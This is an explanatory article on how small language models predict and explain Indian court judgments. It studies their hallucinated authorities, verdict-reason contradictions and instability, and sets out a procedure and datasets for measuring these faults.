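# Hallucination and self-contradiction in small language models that predict and explain court judgments

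## How a small language model is made to predict and explain a judgment

Legal judgment prediction is the task of naming the outcome of a court case from a text about the case. The outcome may be whether an appeal succeeds, whether a state violated a human right, or which charge fits a defendant's conduct. Researchers have worked on this task since at least the 1960s, and *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from the preceding ten years. Most systems are classifiers, programs that return only a label. A large language model can also write reasons for the label in legal prose, but studies seldom test the reasons. Of the 24 judgment-prediction studies in *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, 23 set a classification task and only six set a reasoning task.

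A model's verdict is the outcome label it gives, not the court's actual decision, and its explanation is the text it writes to justify that verdict. Much of the research on models that produce both comes from India and uses small open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B. These models have downloadable weights and roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their explanations are fluent but sometimes cite law that does not exist, contradict themselves, or argue for the side that loses under the verdict. Some of these errors are easier to understand once we know what text the model was given.

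### From the judgment to the answer

On 7 August 2007 the Supreme Court of India decided a dispute between the Central Bank of India and a sugar company, Siriguppa Sugars & Chemicals. The company had pledged its sugar stocks to the bank as security for a loan and had not repaid it. A revenue recovery authority forced the bank to give up the sugar, and a High Court made an interim order that parts of the sale money go to the company's unpaid workers and to the farmers who had supplied its cane. The bank appealed and won. Because it held the pledge, it had to be paid first, and the others could be paid only from any money left over.

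Nigam, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Judgment Reimagined*, use this case to illustrate PredEx, their dataset of Indian judgments with expert explanations. They took the published judgment from the legal search engine IndianKanoon. A judgment states its own result, here in a sentence allowing the appeals, and that part must be removed so that the model can't simply copy it. Nigam and colleagues imply this step but do not clearly describe it. They report discarding judgments whose final decision was hard to discern, and their account of the training examples lists the decision among the inputs. The test inputs almost certainly left it out, though, because their tuned model predicted the right outcome in only about 52% of cases.

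Some judgments are also too long for the model to read in full. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model in this experiment, Llama-2-7B from 2023, had a limit of 4,096 tokens, but the average PredEx judgment runs to about 4,500 and the longest to 117,733. Nigam and colleagues kept only the last 1,000 words of each judgment. They chose the end because Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, who built the earlier Indian dataset, had reported in *ILDC for CJPE* (2021) that they got their best results from the last 512 tokens.

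The end of a judgment is also where the court usually explains itself. Cutting from the front therefore throws away much of the dispute and keeps most of the answer. In the bank's case the surviving text very probably included the court's paragraphs 18 and 19, which say that the High Court was in error, because the tuned model's explanation reproduces those two paragraphs word for word, numbering included. (A public judgment might also have been in the model's original training data, but copying from the prompt is the simpler account.)

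Nigam and colleagues put an instruction before the case text. They prepared 16 wordings with ChatGPT, had legal experts check them, and drew one at random for each case. A typical instruction is to predict acceptance (1) or rejection (0) and then explain the prediction with "important textual evidence from the case". Untuned models got a longer prompt containing two solved examples. The model could generate at most 512 tokens, which often cut the explanation short.

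The tuned model predicted "accepted" for the bank's appeal. Before tuning, it had predicted "rejected" but then generated an argument that the bank should win.

Because the models tended to repeat themselves, Nigam and colleagues kept only the first decision and the first explanation in each output. They also left out cases in which a model returned no result. Both choices are reasonable, but both can hide faults. If the deleted text contained a second, different verdict, the contradiction was deleted with it. If the omitted cases were the hard ones, the score is too high. A score should therefore be reported with coverage, the share of cases on which the system gave a valid verdict.

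### Next words, temperature and tuning

A language model writes by estimating, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs4All*, put it, the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. The program picks a token, appends it, and repeats. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

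The PredEx instruction has the model give its verdict before its explanation, so the written explanation cannot influence the verdict. Every word of the explanation does depend on the verdict, but the verdict is only one part of the context, alongside a thousand words of judgment. No step checks that the explanation agrees with the verdict.

How the program picks a token depends on a setting called temperature. The network gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the program turns scores into probabilities by

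pᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose "accepted" scores 1.0 and "rejected" 0.6, with no other candidates. At T = 1 the model writes "accepted" 60% of the time, at T = 0.5 it does so 69% of the time, and at T = 2 only 55%. At temperature 0 the program always takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, used that setting when they had a language model classify British employment claims. A verdict that looks definite on the page may come from a near tie.

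The probabilities come from training, which has two or three stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a large amount of general text. Instruction tuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and desired answers, raising the probability of each desired answer. Nigam and colleagues did this with five passes through PredEx's 12,178 training cases. Some teams add continued pretraining between these two stages, training the model further to predict the next token in raw legal text. *NYAYAANUMANA and INLEGALLLAMA* (2024) reports using about 138,000 Indian judgments for this stage to train INLegalLlama, a Llama-2-7B variant, before tuning it on PredEx.

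Instruction tuning rewards tokens that match the reference answer and does not directly reward truth or consistency. The reference explanations in PredEx are passages from the judgments, so a model can do very well on this objective by learning to find and copy the right paragraph.

The most obvious reason to use a small model is cost. Nigam and colleagues write that subscription charges and token limits kept them from using models with 40 or 70 billion parameters. The INLegalLlama team cut costs further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and thin matrices of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

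Open weights have other advantages. A court or law firm can run the model on its own machines, so confidential files stay in the building. Watson and colleagues chose DeepSeek v3.1, an open model with far more than 14 billion parameters, for its low cost, reproducibility and possible local deployment. Researchers who have the weights can also retrain a model or inspect its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Commercial services generally don't give access to these activations.

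### Five faults that can occur separately

The bank's case illustrates each kind of error. All the answers in the table are invented, and the court actually accepted the appeal.

| Fault | Definition | Invented example | Why it can stand alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A statement that neither the case text nor the real law supports | "Accepted, because section 412 of the Indian Contract Act ranks a pledge above wages." | The Act has no section 412, but the verdict is right and the reason favours it |
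| Self-contradiction | Two statements in one answer that cannot both be true | "Accepted: the pledge was valid, the bank alone held the warehouse keys, and the company alone held them." | Each claim about the keys could come from one party's recorded submissions |
| Verdict-reason contradiction | An explanation that supports the opposite of the stated verdict | "Rejected, because the pledge gives the bank first claim on the sale money." | The reason is true, and only the label is on the wrong side |
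| Instability | Different verdicts from the same model on the same case in repeated runs | "Accepted, because the bank holds a pledge", then on a second run "Rejected, because the order is only interim." | Either answer is coherent when read by itself |
| Unfaithfulness | An explanation that does not reflect what the verdict depended on | "Accepted, because the pledge gives the bank first claim on the sale money." | Every word is correct, but the verdict would have been the same without the pledge |

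A verdict-reason contradiction is a self-contradiction between the predicted label and the reasons given for it. It is worth naming separately because a user who reads only the label and a user who reads only the reasons get opposite advice.

A model can contradict itself without making anything up, as in the example about the warehouse keys, by copying one sentence from each side's argument. One of two incompatible claims must be false, but the false one can still come from the judgment, because judgments record the losing side's arguments at length, often without marking in every sentence that counsel is speaking.

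Unfaithfulness is the hardest of the five to detect. In the table's last row, the verdict might have depended on a stray phrase near the end of the text, such as "in error", and not on the pledge. The answer alone wouldn't show this, so someone would have to change the input or the model's internals and see whether the verdict changes. Instability is easier to detect, because running the same case several times and comparing the labels is enough.

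A wrong verdict is separate from these faults. A model can reject the bank's appeal in every run, with reasons that are accurate, consistent and faithful to what the verdict was based on, and still get the case wrong. A correct verdict can also come with any of the other faults except, strictly, instability, because when the verdict changes between runs, at least one run must be wrong.

### The entailment check

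The entailment check is a common tool for detecting hallucinations and contradictions. A person, or a model trained for the task, determines whether one text (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise might be the court's finding that the company pledged the sugar for a loan and had not repaid it. This premise supports "the bank was a creditor of the company", contradicts "the company had cleared its debt", and leaves open "the loan was for ten million rupees".

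What the check detects depends on which texts go in:

- With the case text as premise and a sentence of the explanation as hypothesis, "contradicts" points to a hallucination about the case, and "leaves open" to a possible one.
- With the explanation as premise and "the appeal should succeed" as hypothesis, the result should match the verdict. If it comes out opposed, there is a verdict-reason contradiction.
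- With two sentences from the same explanation, "contradicts" means a self-contradiction. An explanation of 20 sentences has 190 such pairs.

A model can get a "leaves open" result either by correctly citing a statute the judgment never mentions or by inventing one. The case text is not enough to tell these apart, so someone has to look up the statute. An automatic checker also makes mistakes, and a long judgment that reports both sides' arguments is a difficult premise because some sentence in it will support nearly anything. The check cannot detect unfaithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation can agree with both the case and the verdict.

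### What the datasets hold and how to read a score

The Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), from Malik and colleagues, contains 34,816 Supreme Court of India judgments from 1947 to April 2020. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) reports that 32,305 are for training, 994 for validation and 1,517 for testing. Legal experts marked the sentences that justify the outcome in 56 of the judgments. According to *Falkor-IRAC* (2026), ILDC is still the standard Indian benchmark.

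One judgment often decides several claims. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) describes how the main version of ILDC labels the whole document "accept" if at least one claim succeeds. An explanation that mostly discusses the failed claims can therefore look like a verdict-reason contradiction when it accurately describes a mixed result.

PredEx is smaller and much more heavily annotated. Nigam and colleagues collected about 20,000 judgments at random from the Supreme Court and the High Courts and ended with 15,222, of which 3,044 form a test set with exactly half acceptances. Ten annotators, mostly third- and fourth-year law students, marked the explanations between April 2022 and October 2023. They were asked to extract the passages central to the judge's reasoning without adding their own. One annotator read each judgment, and senior experts settled the doubtful ones.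 Newer systems use the same material. For example, *Vichara* (2026), which works in stages and scores higher, runs on the PredEx test set and the 56 expert-marked ILDC cases.

China's CAIL2018 is far larger, with 2,676,075 criminal cases. A system reads a description of the facts and predicts the relevant law articles (from 183), the charges (from 202) and the length of the prison term. The best-known set from the European Court of Human Rights, which Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2019, has 11,478 cases, labelled with whether the court found a violation and of which articles. Neither set includes explanations written by experts, so both are less useful than the Indian data for studying faulty reasons.

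Accuracy is the share of a model's verdicts that match the court's decisions. On a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected appeals, random guessing scores 50% on average, and so does a model that rejects every appeal. With 3,044 cases, guessing will usually score within about 1.8 percentage points of 50%. With the 56 cases in the small expert set, the margin is about 13 points, so a score of 60% there is weak evidence that the model does better than guessing.

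A model that always gives the same answer gets a low macro F1. For each outcome, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right, and recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the model predicted correctly. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores across outcomes. On the balanced test, the model that rejects everything has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is 0.67 for rejections and 0 for acceptances, so its macro F1 is only 0.33. When Nigam and colleagues asked untuned Llama-2-7B to predict and explain, it had an accuracy of 50.3% and a macro F1 of 0.38, so it was probably giving nearly every case the same verdict.

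### Forecasting a decision or finding it in the text

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) distinguishes three tasks that are all called "prediction". In outcome identification, the system finds the verdict stated in the text. In outcome-based judgement categorisation, the verdict has been removed, and the system sorts judgments by outcome using the remaining text. In outcome forecasting, the system uses only material that existed before the court ruled. When interpreting a score, the most important distinction is between forecasting and the other two tasks, because in those two the system recovers an outcome from a text whose author already knew it.

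| Dataset | What the model reads | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ILDC | Judgment with the final decision removed | Outcome-based categorisation |
| PredEx | End of a judgment with the final decision removed | Outcome-based categorisation |
| CAIL2018 | Facts as the judgment states them | Outcome-based categorisation |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2019 set | Facts section of the judgment | Outcome-based categorisation |
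| European Court of Human Rights, communicated cases | Summary that the court publishes before it rules | Forecasting |

Testing on newer cases does not turn the task into forecasting if the input is still the judgment. The INLegalLlama team tested its classifiers this way, on judgments from January 2020 to April 2024, to see how they held up over time. Restricting the input to facts helps only in part. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* does this for ILDC, using a classifier to extract the sentences that state facts, statutes and precedents. That removes much of the court's reasoning but keeps its version of the facts. Medvedeva and McBride explain that this version is not neutral, because the judge decides whom to believe when the parties dispute what happened, and the judgment then reports the facts that matter under the rule the judge applied. By their count,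 only 12 of the 171 papers used data fit for forecasting. Three years later, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) reports the same problem in many studies.

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, compared predicting rulings from the text of the final judgment with predicting them from documents written earlier in the same cases. The European Court of Human Rights sends some applications to the government concerned, with a summary of the facts and a list of questions, often years before it rules. The team trained three kinds of classifier on these "communicated cases" and again on the facts sections of the eventual judgments. For rulings from 2019, the best classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.92 on the judgments, while the same design reached 0.64 on the communicated cases. From 2016 to 2019, scores ranged from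 0.75 to 0.92 on the judgments and from 0.58 to 0.67 on the communicated cases. In 2020 the gap disappeared because scores on the judgments fell to about 0.6, and the team could not find out why.

Trimming the judgments' facts to the length of the communicated cases made little difference, so length does not explain the drop. But a communicated case gives only the applicant's side, so some of the drop must come from missing information rather than the loss of hindsight, as Watson and colleagues also point out. We cannot tell from the experiment how much of the drop is due to missing information.

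Documents from before the ruling are rarely available for the UK Employment Tribunal, so Watson and colleagues searched summaries of its judgments, covering 33,158 claims, for phrases that give away the outcome. A simple classifier that used only 200 such phrases, including "claimant failed to", scored a macro F1 of 56.1 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for one that used the full vocabulary. The full-vocabulary classifier still scored 61.6 when retrained without the 200 phrases. They think this suggests that the summaries contain useful signal beyond the giveaways. They may be right, but a language model chose the phrases, and its choices matched a law professor's only 53% of the time on a sample of 30, so other giveaways probably remained.

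The Indian inputs contain whole paragraphs of the court's reasoning, which reveal far more than stray phrases do. Scores on ILDC and PredEx are therefore poor estimates of how well a model would forecast a pending appeal. But these inputs are useful for studying faulty explanations, because the prompt often includes the court's reasons and a reader can compare the model's explanation with them. When a model predicts the wrong outcome despite having those reasons in its prompt, the unpredictability of judges does little to explain the error.

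## Contradictions inside a single answer

The appendix to the PredEx paper prints three faulty answers to real appeals, from Zephyr-7B-beta, Llama-2-7B and Gemini Pro. All three models date from 2023, and Gemini Pro is a commercial model rather than a small open one. Nigam and colleagues present the answers as examples of hallucination, but in two of them the more serious fault is a contradiction.

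### Three answers from the PredEx appendix

Zephyr's answer contains two complete but opposite predictions for an appeal about a notice to revise a tax assessment list. The notice came after the 1997–98 tax year had ended. One prediction has the label 1 and the words "The appeal is likely to be allowed", and the other has the label 0 and "The appeal is not likely to be allowed". Their reasons are almost word for word the same until the last sentence: the notice came too late for 1997–98 but could still change the list for 1998–99. The last sentences differ over which year the appeal concerned. The first prediction concludes that the appeal should succeed because the 1998–99 revision was valid, and the second that it should fail because the dispute is about 1997–98. The court accepted the appeal.

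Llama-2-7B's answer, from before tuning, is about the Central Bank of India's appeal over the pledged sugar. The decision is "Rejected". The explanation then makes three points:

- A pawnee, meaning a creditor who holds goods as security, ranks ahead of a secured creditor.
- The workers and the Cane Commissioner, who claimed money for the cane growers, are only unsecured creditors and cannot prevail over the bank.
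- The High Court made an error, and the Supreme Court will reverse its order.

All three points favour the bank, which was the appellant. But the final sentence combines a loss for the bank ("the case will be rejected") with a win (its rights "will be upheld").

In a note on this answer's errors, Nigam and colleagues list the switch from "secured" to "unsecured" creditors and the citations of paragraphs 15 and 16, which do not contain what the model attributed to them. They don't mention that the reasons support the opposite of the verdict, which would matter far more to a lawyer for the bank than a wrong paragraph number.

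The switch between "secured" and "unsecured" is also less clear than the note suggests. The first statement is about "a secured creditor" in general, without naming the workers or the cane growers. The note's interpretation that it refers to them is probably correct, because the same sentence mentions the absence of a liquidation, which is how the court described their position. But an entailment check that compared only the two statements could easily return "leaves open".

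In a case about the tax treatment of interest on borrowed money, Gemini Pro gave its decision as a Chinese character, although the prompt and the case were in English. It switched to Chinese in a few cases. The appendix describes the character without printing it, so we cannot tell whether it was a translation of "rejected" or something unrelated. The explanation, which is in English, recounts a High Court's view that a taxpayer need not show that the borrowing was necessary, but ends without indicating whether the Supreme Court agreed.

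These answers suggest four classes of fault:

| Class | Example | What a checker must compare |
|---|---|---|
| Two verdicts | Zephyr: the appeal is likely and not likely to succeed | Every outcome label in the raw output |
| Verdict against reasons | Llama-2: "Rejected", but the appellant should win | The stated label and the outcome that the reasons support |
| Fact against fact | Llama-2: the same creditors are secured, then unsecured | Pairs of statements in the explanation |
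| Malformed output | Gemini Pro: a Chinese character as the decision | The label and the list of permitted labels |

Malformed output should be counted even though it is not a contradiction, because an answer without a usable verdict cannot go through the other checks. Malformed output also includes text that breaks off early or repeats itself. Repetition is often harmless, but Zephyr's second prediction mostly repeats the first and reverses its conclusion.

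### How the clean-up hid the errors

PredEx cannot show how often these faults occur, because Nigam and colleagues cleaned the outputs before scoring them. They kept only the first decision and explanation, which removes half of the Zephyr answer and the contradiction with it. The remaining half predicts that the appeal will succeed and gives a coherent explanation. Since the appeal did succeed, the answer counts as correct. If the model had generated the same two predictions in the opposite order, the answer would count as wrong, and the contradiction would still be missing from the data.

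Dropping the cases with no result distorts the score in a different way. Suppose a model gets 1,000 appeals, returns no result for 100 of them and predicts 500 correctly. Its accuracy is 50% on all the cases but 55.6% if those 100 are dropped. The paper also leaves unclear whether Gemini Pro's Chinese decisions were counted as wrong or as missing.

Counting unanswered cases as errors can change which system scores higher. *Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) compared two ways of deciding whether employment claims in the United Kingdom met their filing deadline. In the first, a language model answered directly. In the second, a model extracted the dates and a conventional program did the arithmetic. The 427 test cases were real judgments with the dismissal date changed. On the cases that both systems answered, the second system was right 90.2% of the time and the first 61.2%.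 But the second system declined to answer about a third of the cases. When those were counted as errors, its accuracy fell to 60.4%, below the 64.6% for direct answering.

The Llama-2 answer shows that contradictions between verdict and reasons remain after the PredEx clean-up. The scoring does not detect them because it assesses verdict and explanation separately, so the contradiction rate on PredEx is unknown. Nigam and colleagues compared verdicts with the court's decisions. They compared explanations with the experts' extracts, by shared words and by meaning, and had legal experts rate the explanations for 50 cases on accuracy, relevance and completeness. The Llama-2 answer gets no credit for its verdict, but its explanation could score quite well because it follows much of the court's argument.

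### A procedure for finding contradictions

Measuring the rate requires the raw output, before any clean-up. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Extract every verdict in the output, whether it is a number, a word or a sentence such as "the appeal will succeed". If two verdicts differ, record a contradiction. If there is no permitted verdict, record the output as malformed.
2. Hide the stated verdict, including every place where the explanation repeats it.
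3. Give the remaining reasons to a checker, either a person or a model, along with a note of who appealed and what the lower court ordered. Ask whether the reasons favour the appellant, favour the respondent or leave the outcome open.
4. Compare the inferred outcome with the stated verdict, and label the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear.
5. Compare the factual statements in the explanation with one another.
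6. Have people repeat the check on a sample that includes answers the checker passed.

In the Llama-2 answer, step 2 removes "rejected" from the decision and from the sentences that repeat it. The remaining reasons are that the bank outranks the other creditors and that the High Court made an error. A checker who knows that the bank appealed would infer "accepted" from these reasons, so the explanation contradicts the decision. Gemini Pro's answer fails at step 1, and its explanation would be unclear at step 4.

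Hiding restatements of the outcome from the checker matters because some explanations contain little else. *NyayaRAG* (2025), which tested a Llama-3-8B model on Indian cases, includes a sample in which the appeal fails partly because "the present court also dismissed the second appeals". A checker that saw this sentence would probably label the answer consistent, although the quoted part only repeats the outcome. Without it, the remaining reason is mainly that the lower courts had found a transaction valid. That points to an outcome only if the checker knows who was challenging the transaction, so it needs a note of who appealed. It should not get the full judgment, because it might then work out who ought to win instead of reading the model's reasons.

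Appeals with mixed results are a problem for the procedure. In Zephyr's tax case, the appendix gives a one-sentence expert explanation that the Supreme Court approved the High Court's treatment of the first issue. On its own, that sentence suggests the appeal was rejected, but it succeeded, so a strict checker would flag even the expert's answer as a contradiction.

Step 5 is harder to automate. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) used a language model to evaluate 875 chains of legal reasoning, with about 4,844 steps in total. In a single call, the evaluator detected few of the factual hallucinations. These hallucinations conflicted with the facts of a given scenario, not with other statements in the same answer, but a single pass over a long explanation could well miss both kinds of conflict.

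A checker's own errors can swamp the result when contradictions are rare. Let *r* be the true share of contradictory answers, *s* the share of real contradictions that the checker flags, and *f* the share of consistent answers that it flags by mistake. The share it reports is

*o* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

and so the true share is *r* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). If 5% of answers are contradictory and the checker has *s* = 90% and *f* = 10%, it reports 14%, and about two-thirds of its alarms are false. The human sample in step 6 makes it possible to estimate *s* and *f*.

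### Audits in code review, graded answers and tribunal deadlines

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, ran an audit of this type on code review. They asked five models whether programs met their written requirements, using more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. Two of their prompts asked for an explanation as well as a yes or no. GPT-4o then labelled each pair of verdict and explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear. They instructed it to ignore whether the program worked and judge only whether the explanation supported the verdict.

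The audit found 61 contradictions for GPT-4o, 98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 147 for Gemini-2.0-flash and 158 for Mistral-Small-3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. Jin and Chen do not report rates, but each model gave nearly 3,000 answers across the two prompts, so the counts come to about 2% for GPT-4o, 3% for Llama and 5% for the other two. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because one of the prompts requested an explanation only after a "no". The paper gives no error rate for the checker, GPT-4o, which also checked its own answers.

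Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself much more often when it answered "yes" than its overall rate suggests. In 73% of its contradictions, the verdict was "yes" but the explanation described faults in the program. The model seldom answered "yes" (about 215 times, judging by the paper's error rates), so roughly a third of its "yes" verdicts came with reasons for "no". The longer prompt may be partly responsible, because it included a step for explaining what was wrong with the program, and the model may have completed that step even after answering "yes". GPT-4o mostly made the opposite error, with a "no" verdict and a favourable explanation in 93% of its contradictions. A legal audit should therefore report contradictions separately for "accepted" and "rejected" verdicts, especially when a model mostly gives one of them.

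In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models compare pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. On each of five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, the models chose the better response or a tie and explained why. An automatic entailment checker then inferred the choice from the reasons alone, as in step 3 above. Its inference matched the model's stated choice 60.1% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, 64.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 86.9% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the highest score.

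The checker's 40% mismatch rate for Llama-3.1-8B is not a reliable measure of how often the model contradicted itself, because some mismatches were probably the checker's errors. The same checker matched only 82.7% of the verdicts that people had given with their own written reasons. Human readers who did the same task with 75 of those explanations recovered the right choice 99% of the time, so the checker probably caused most of the shortfall. Llama-3.1-8B's match rate was about 23 points below that of the human writers, which is better evidence that the small model was less consistent, although vague writing could also produce such a gap.

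These figures also cover only answers with a usable verdict. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked for verdicts without reasons, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Phi-4-mini gave a usable verdict 63% to 74% of the time. The study counts missing verdicts as errors in its macro F1 scores, which is stricter than the PredEx practice of dropping them. Its parser also accepted answers that departed from the requested format. Across all twelve models, 76.9% of outputs followed the format exactly, but the parser recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts.

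When models made choices that the annotators disagreed with, their explanations usually supported those choices. Human readers inferred the model's wrong choice from 87% of these explanations and the correct choice from only 2%. The automatic checker put these figures at 70% and 14%, so it greatly overstated how common contradictions were. Llama-2's answer in the bank's case, which gave the wrong label but reasons for the right outcome, matches the rare 2% pattern. Most of the twelve models were much larger than Llama-2-7B, so this pattern may be more common among small models. A model that never contradicted itself could still be wrong just as often.

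The closest measurement in law is the deadline study by Zhyrko and colleagues, which used six judgments of the UK Employment Appeal Tribunal from 2025 and 2026. They tested one judgment under two statutes, which made seven cases. They removed every sentence that stated the deadline, the day count or the conclusion about timeliness. Each model then had to give a deadline, a verdict of timely or late, and its working. In two of seven responses from the strongest model, the working contradicted the verdict. The total across three GPT models was six of 21 responses, and in all six the model called a late claim timely.

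Six of 21 is 29%, but the sample is tiny. Even if the 21 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 50%, and they are not, because all three models answered the same seven cases. The task is also narrower than predicting an appeal, and these were commercial models. But the result shows that models much newer and stronger than those in the PredEx appendix still make this error on real legal cases. A contradiction is also easier to confirm here than in a legal argument, because the checker only has to compare two dates.

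### Possible causes

Nigam and colleagues did not test what caused the three faulty answers, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

These contradictions may arise because the model gives its verdict before its reasons. PredEx uses this order, as do later Indian systems, including *NyayaRAG* and *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), which also uses Llama-3-8B. If "accepted" and "rejected" have nearly equal probability, the model may pick the wrong label and then follow the court's own reasoning, which is in the prompt and supports the opposite verdict. This would explain the Llama-2 answer very well. Generating the reasons first may be an easy remedy.

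Evidence from a study of answer grading does not support asking a model for its reasons before its verdict as a way to reduce contradictions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met given criteria. Each model wrote a short critique either before or after its true-or-false verdict, and a larger model checked whether the critique supported the verdict. In seven of eight settings, the two were more consistent when the verdict came first. Mikhailov and colleagues asked for the reasons first, and the small models still had the lowest consistency.

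A model that has already produced a verdict can write reasons to fit it, which may be why putting the verdict first did better. But those critiques were short, and the prompts did not contain a judge's reasoning for the model to copy. In PredEx, the court's reasoning may influence the explanation more than the model's verdict does. Running the same PredEx cases in both orders would show whether putting the verdict first helps there too.

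Zephyr's double answer may come from the prompt. The PredEx prompt for untuned models defines both labels and shows two solved cases, each with a prediction and an explanation. A model that continues this pattern could write two predictions, one for each label. Changing the number of solved cases would test this.

Layout affects the verdicts of small models in other tasks. When Mikhailov and colleagues showed models the same two responses in both orders, Qwen2.5-7B chose the first response both times in 45.7% of comparisons and Llama-3.1-8B in 34.0%, against 1.0% for GPT-5. They varied the order of responses, not labels, but a verdict that depends on layout need not agree with an explanation drawn from the case. Something similar may have happened with the tribunal deadlines. Zhyrko and colleagues point out that the direction of an appeal hints at the original verdict, because a party appeals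 a ruling it lost. A model could take its verdict from that hint and its working from the dates.

Appeals that raise several questions may be especially prone to contradiction. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model became much less consistent when it had to judge all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time. The larger model showed no clear pattern. Zephyr's answer, which mixes up two tax years, looks like a small case of the same problem.

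Training on the verdict label alone would not correct these contradictions. *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) tuned Llama-2-7B with a reward that depended only on whether the verdict was correct, so an answer that gave the correct verdict but argued for the losing side would earn the full reward.

The word "rejected" is ambiguous, since it can refer to the appeal or to the lower court's order. Llama-2's answer about the sugar is almost coherent if "rejected" refers to the High Court's order. The prompt makes this reading less likely, because it defined the label 0 as rejection of the appeal, but in its explanation the model predicts that "the case" will fail, which is vaguer. Some of the instructions in *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* avoid the ambiguity by having the model say whether the outcome is favourable to the appellant. To test for the ambiguity directly, researchers could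 ask the model, for each appeal, whether the appellant wins and whether the lower court's order stands. If the model's reasons agree with those answers much more often than with "accepted" or "rejected", many of the apparent contradictions come from the wording of the label.

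## Invented facts, statutes and precedents

An explanation can agree with its verdict, contain no contradiction and still rest on something the model made up. Four errors of this type need separate names, because a checker has to consult different texts to find them:

- a fact that does not appear in the case text
- an authority, meaning a statute or an earlier judgment, that does not exist
- a real authority that does not say what the model claims it says
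- a real authority that does not apply to the case

### Examples of the four errors

*LLMs – the Good, the Bad or the Indispensable?* (Vats, Zope and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial GPT-3.5 models on Indian Supreme Court cases. In one task, the model read the facts of a case, chose the applicable statutes from a list in the prompt, and copied the words that made each statute apply.

In one case, according to the expert explanation, the appellant stabbed two people with a dagger and both died on the spot. The model's explanation adds a quarrel in which someone called a woman "the root of all troubles" before the appellant attacked the second victim. Vats and colleagues report factual inaccuracies in this passage but do not list them. Some of the extra detail may be genuine, since the model was asked for words from the case, and telling the copied details from the invented ones would require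 checking the case text.

The list of statutes in that prompt left little room for inventing one. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives clearer examples from commercial models that were asked about Ukrainian law. Their answers cited article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at article 1308, and article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at article 193. An invented precedent is harder to recognise by its number. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a nonexistent case that a litigant without a lawyer cited to a federal court in Nevada.

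The same paper has an example of the third error. A lawyer in a Pennsylvania defamation case cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real 2007 decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the exact defamatory words and where they came from. The decision doesn't discuss that rule. Llama-2's wrong paragraph references in the sugar case are a milder form of the same error.

Vats and colleagues probably have an Indian example in their tables, although they do not comment on it. For section 321 of the Indian Penal Code, the model quoted a punishment of up to one year in prison for causing hurt. That wording comes from section 323, while section 321 only defines the offence. But the prompt supplied a description of each statute, so the model may have correctly copied a mislabelled description.

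Most of the errors in those tables are of the fourth kind. For a sexual assault case the model listed 18 provisions, including those on murder and forgery, but only two of the five that applied. In a dispute over import duty, the words "custom" and "tariff" apparently led it to list the Customs Tariff Act, although the reference answer contains only two constitutional provisions. In another case a woman died, apparently of poison, after her husband and mother-in-law had harassed her for money. The model listed attempted murder and unlawful assembly but missed dowry death, the offence that Indian law created for such cases. A senior legal expert gave the model's statute explanations an average of 4.27 out of 10 on 13 cases.

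It is better to separate the third and fourth errors, because a checker can find the third by reading the authority alone but also needs the facts of the case to find the fourth. *LexAgentHallu*, a 2026 benchmark of Chinese law, puts both in one class.

### How often models invent law

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested three commercial models on 21 essay questions under three prompts, which gave 189 answers. A law graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent. A mention counted as a hallucination if its name or number matched nothing real, or if its quoted content contradicted the source. The count therefore combines the second and third errors and leaves out the fourth.

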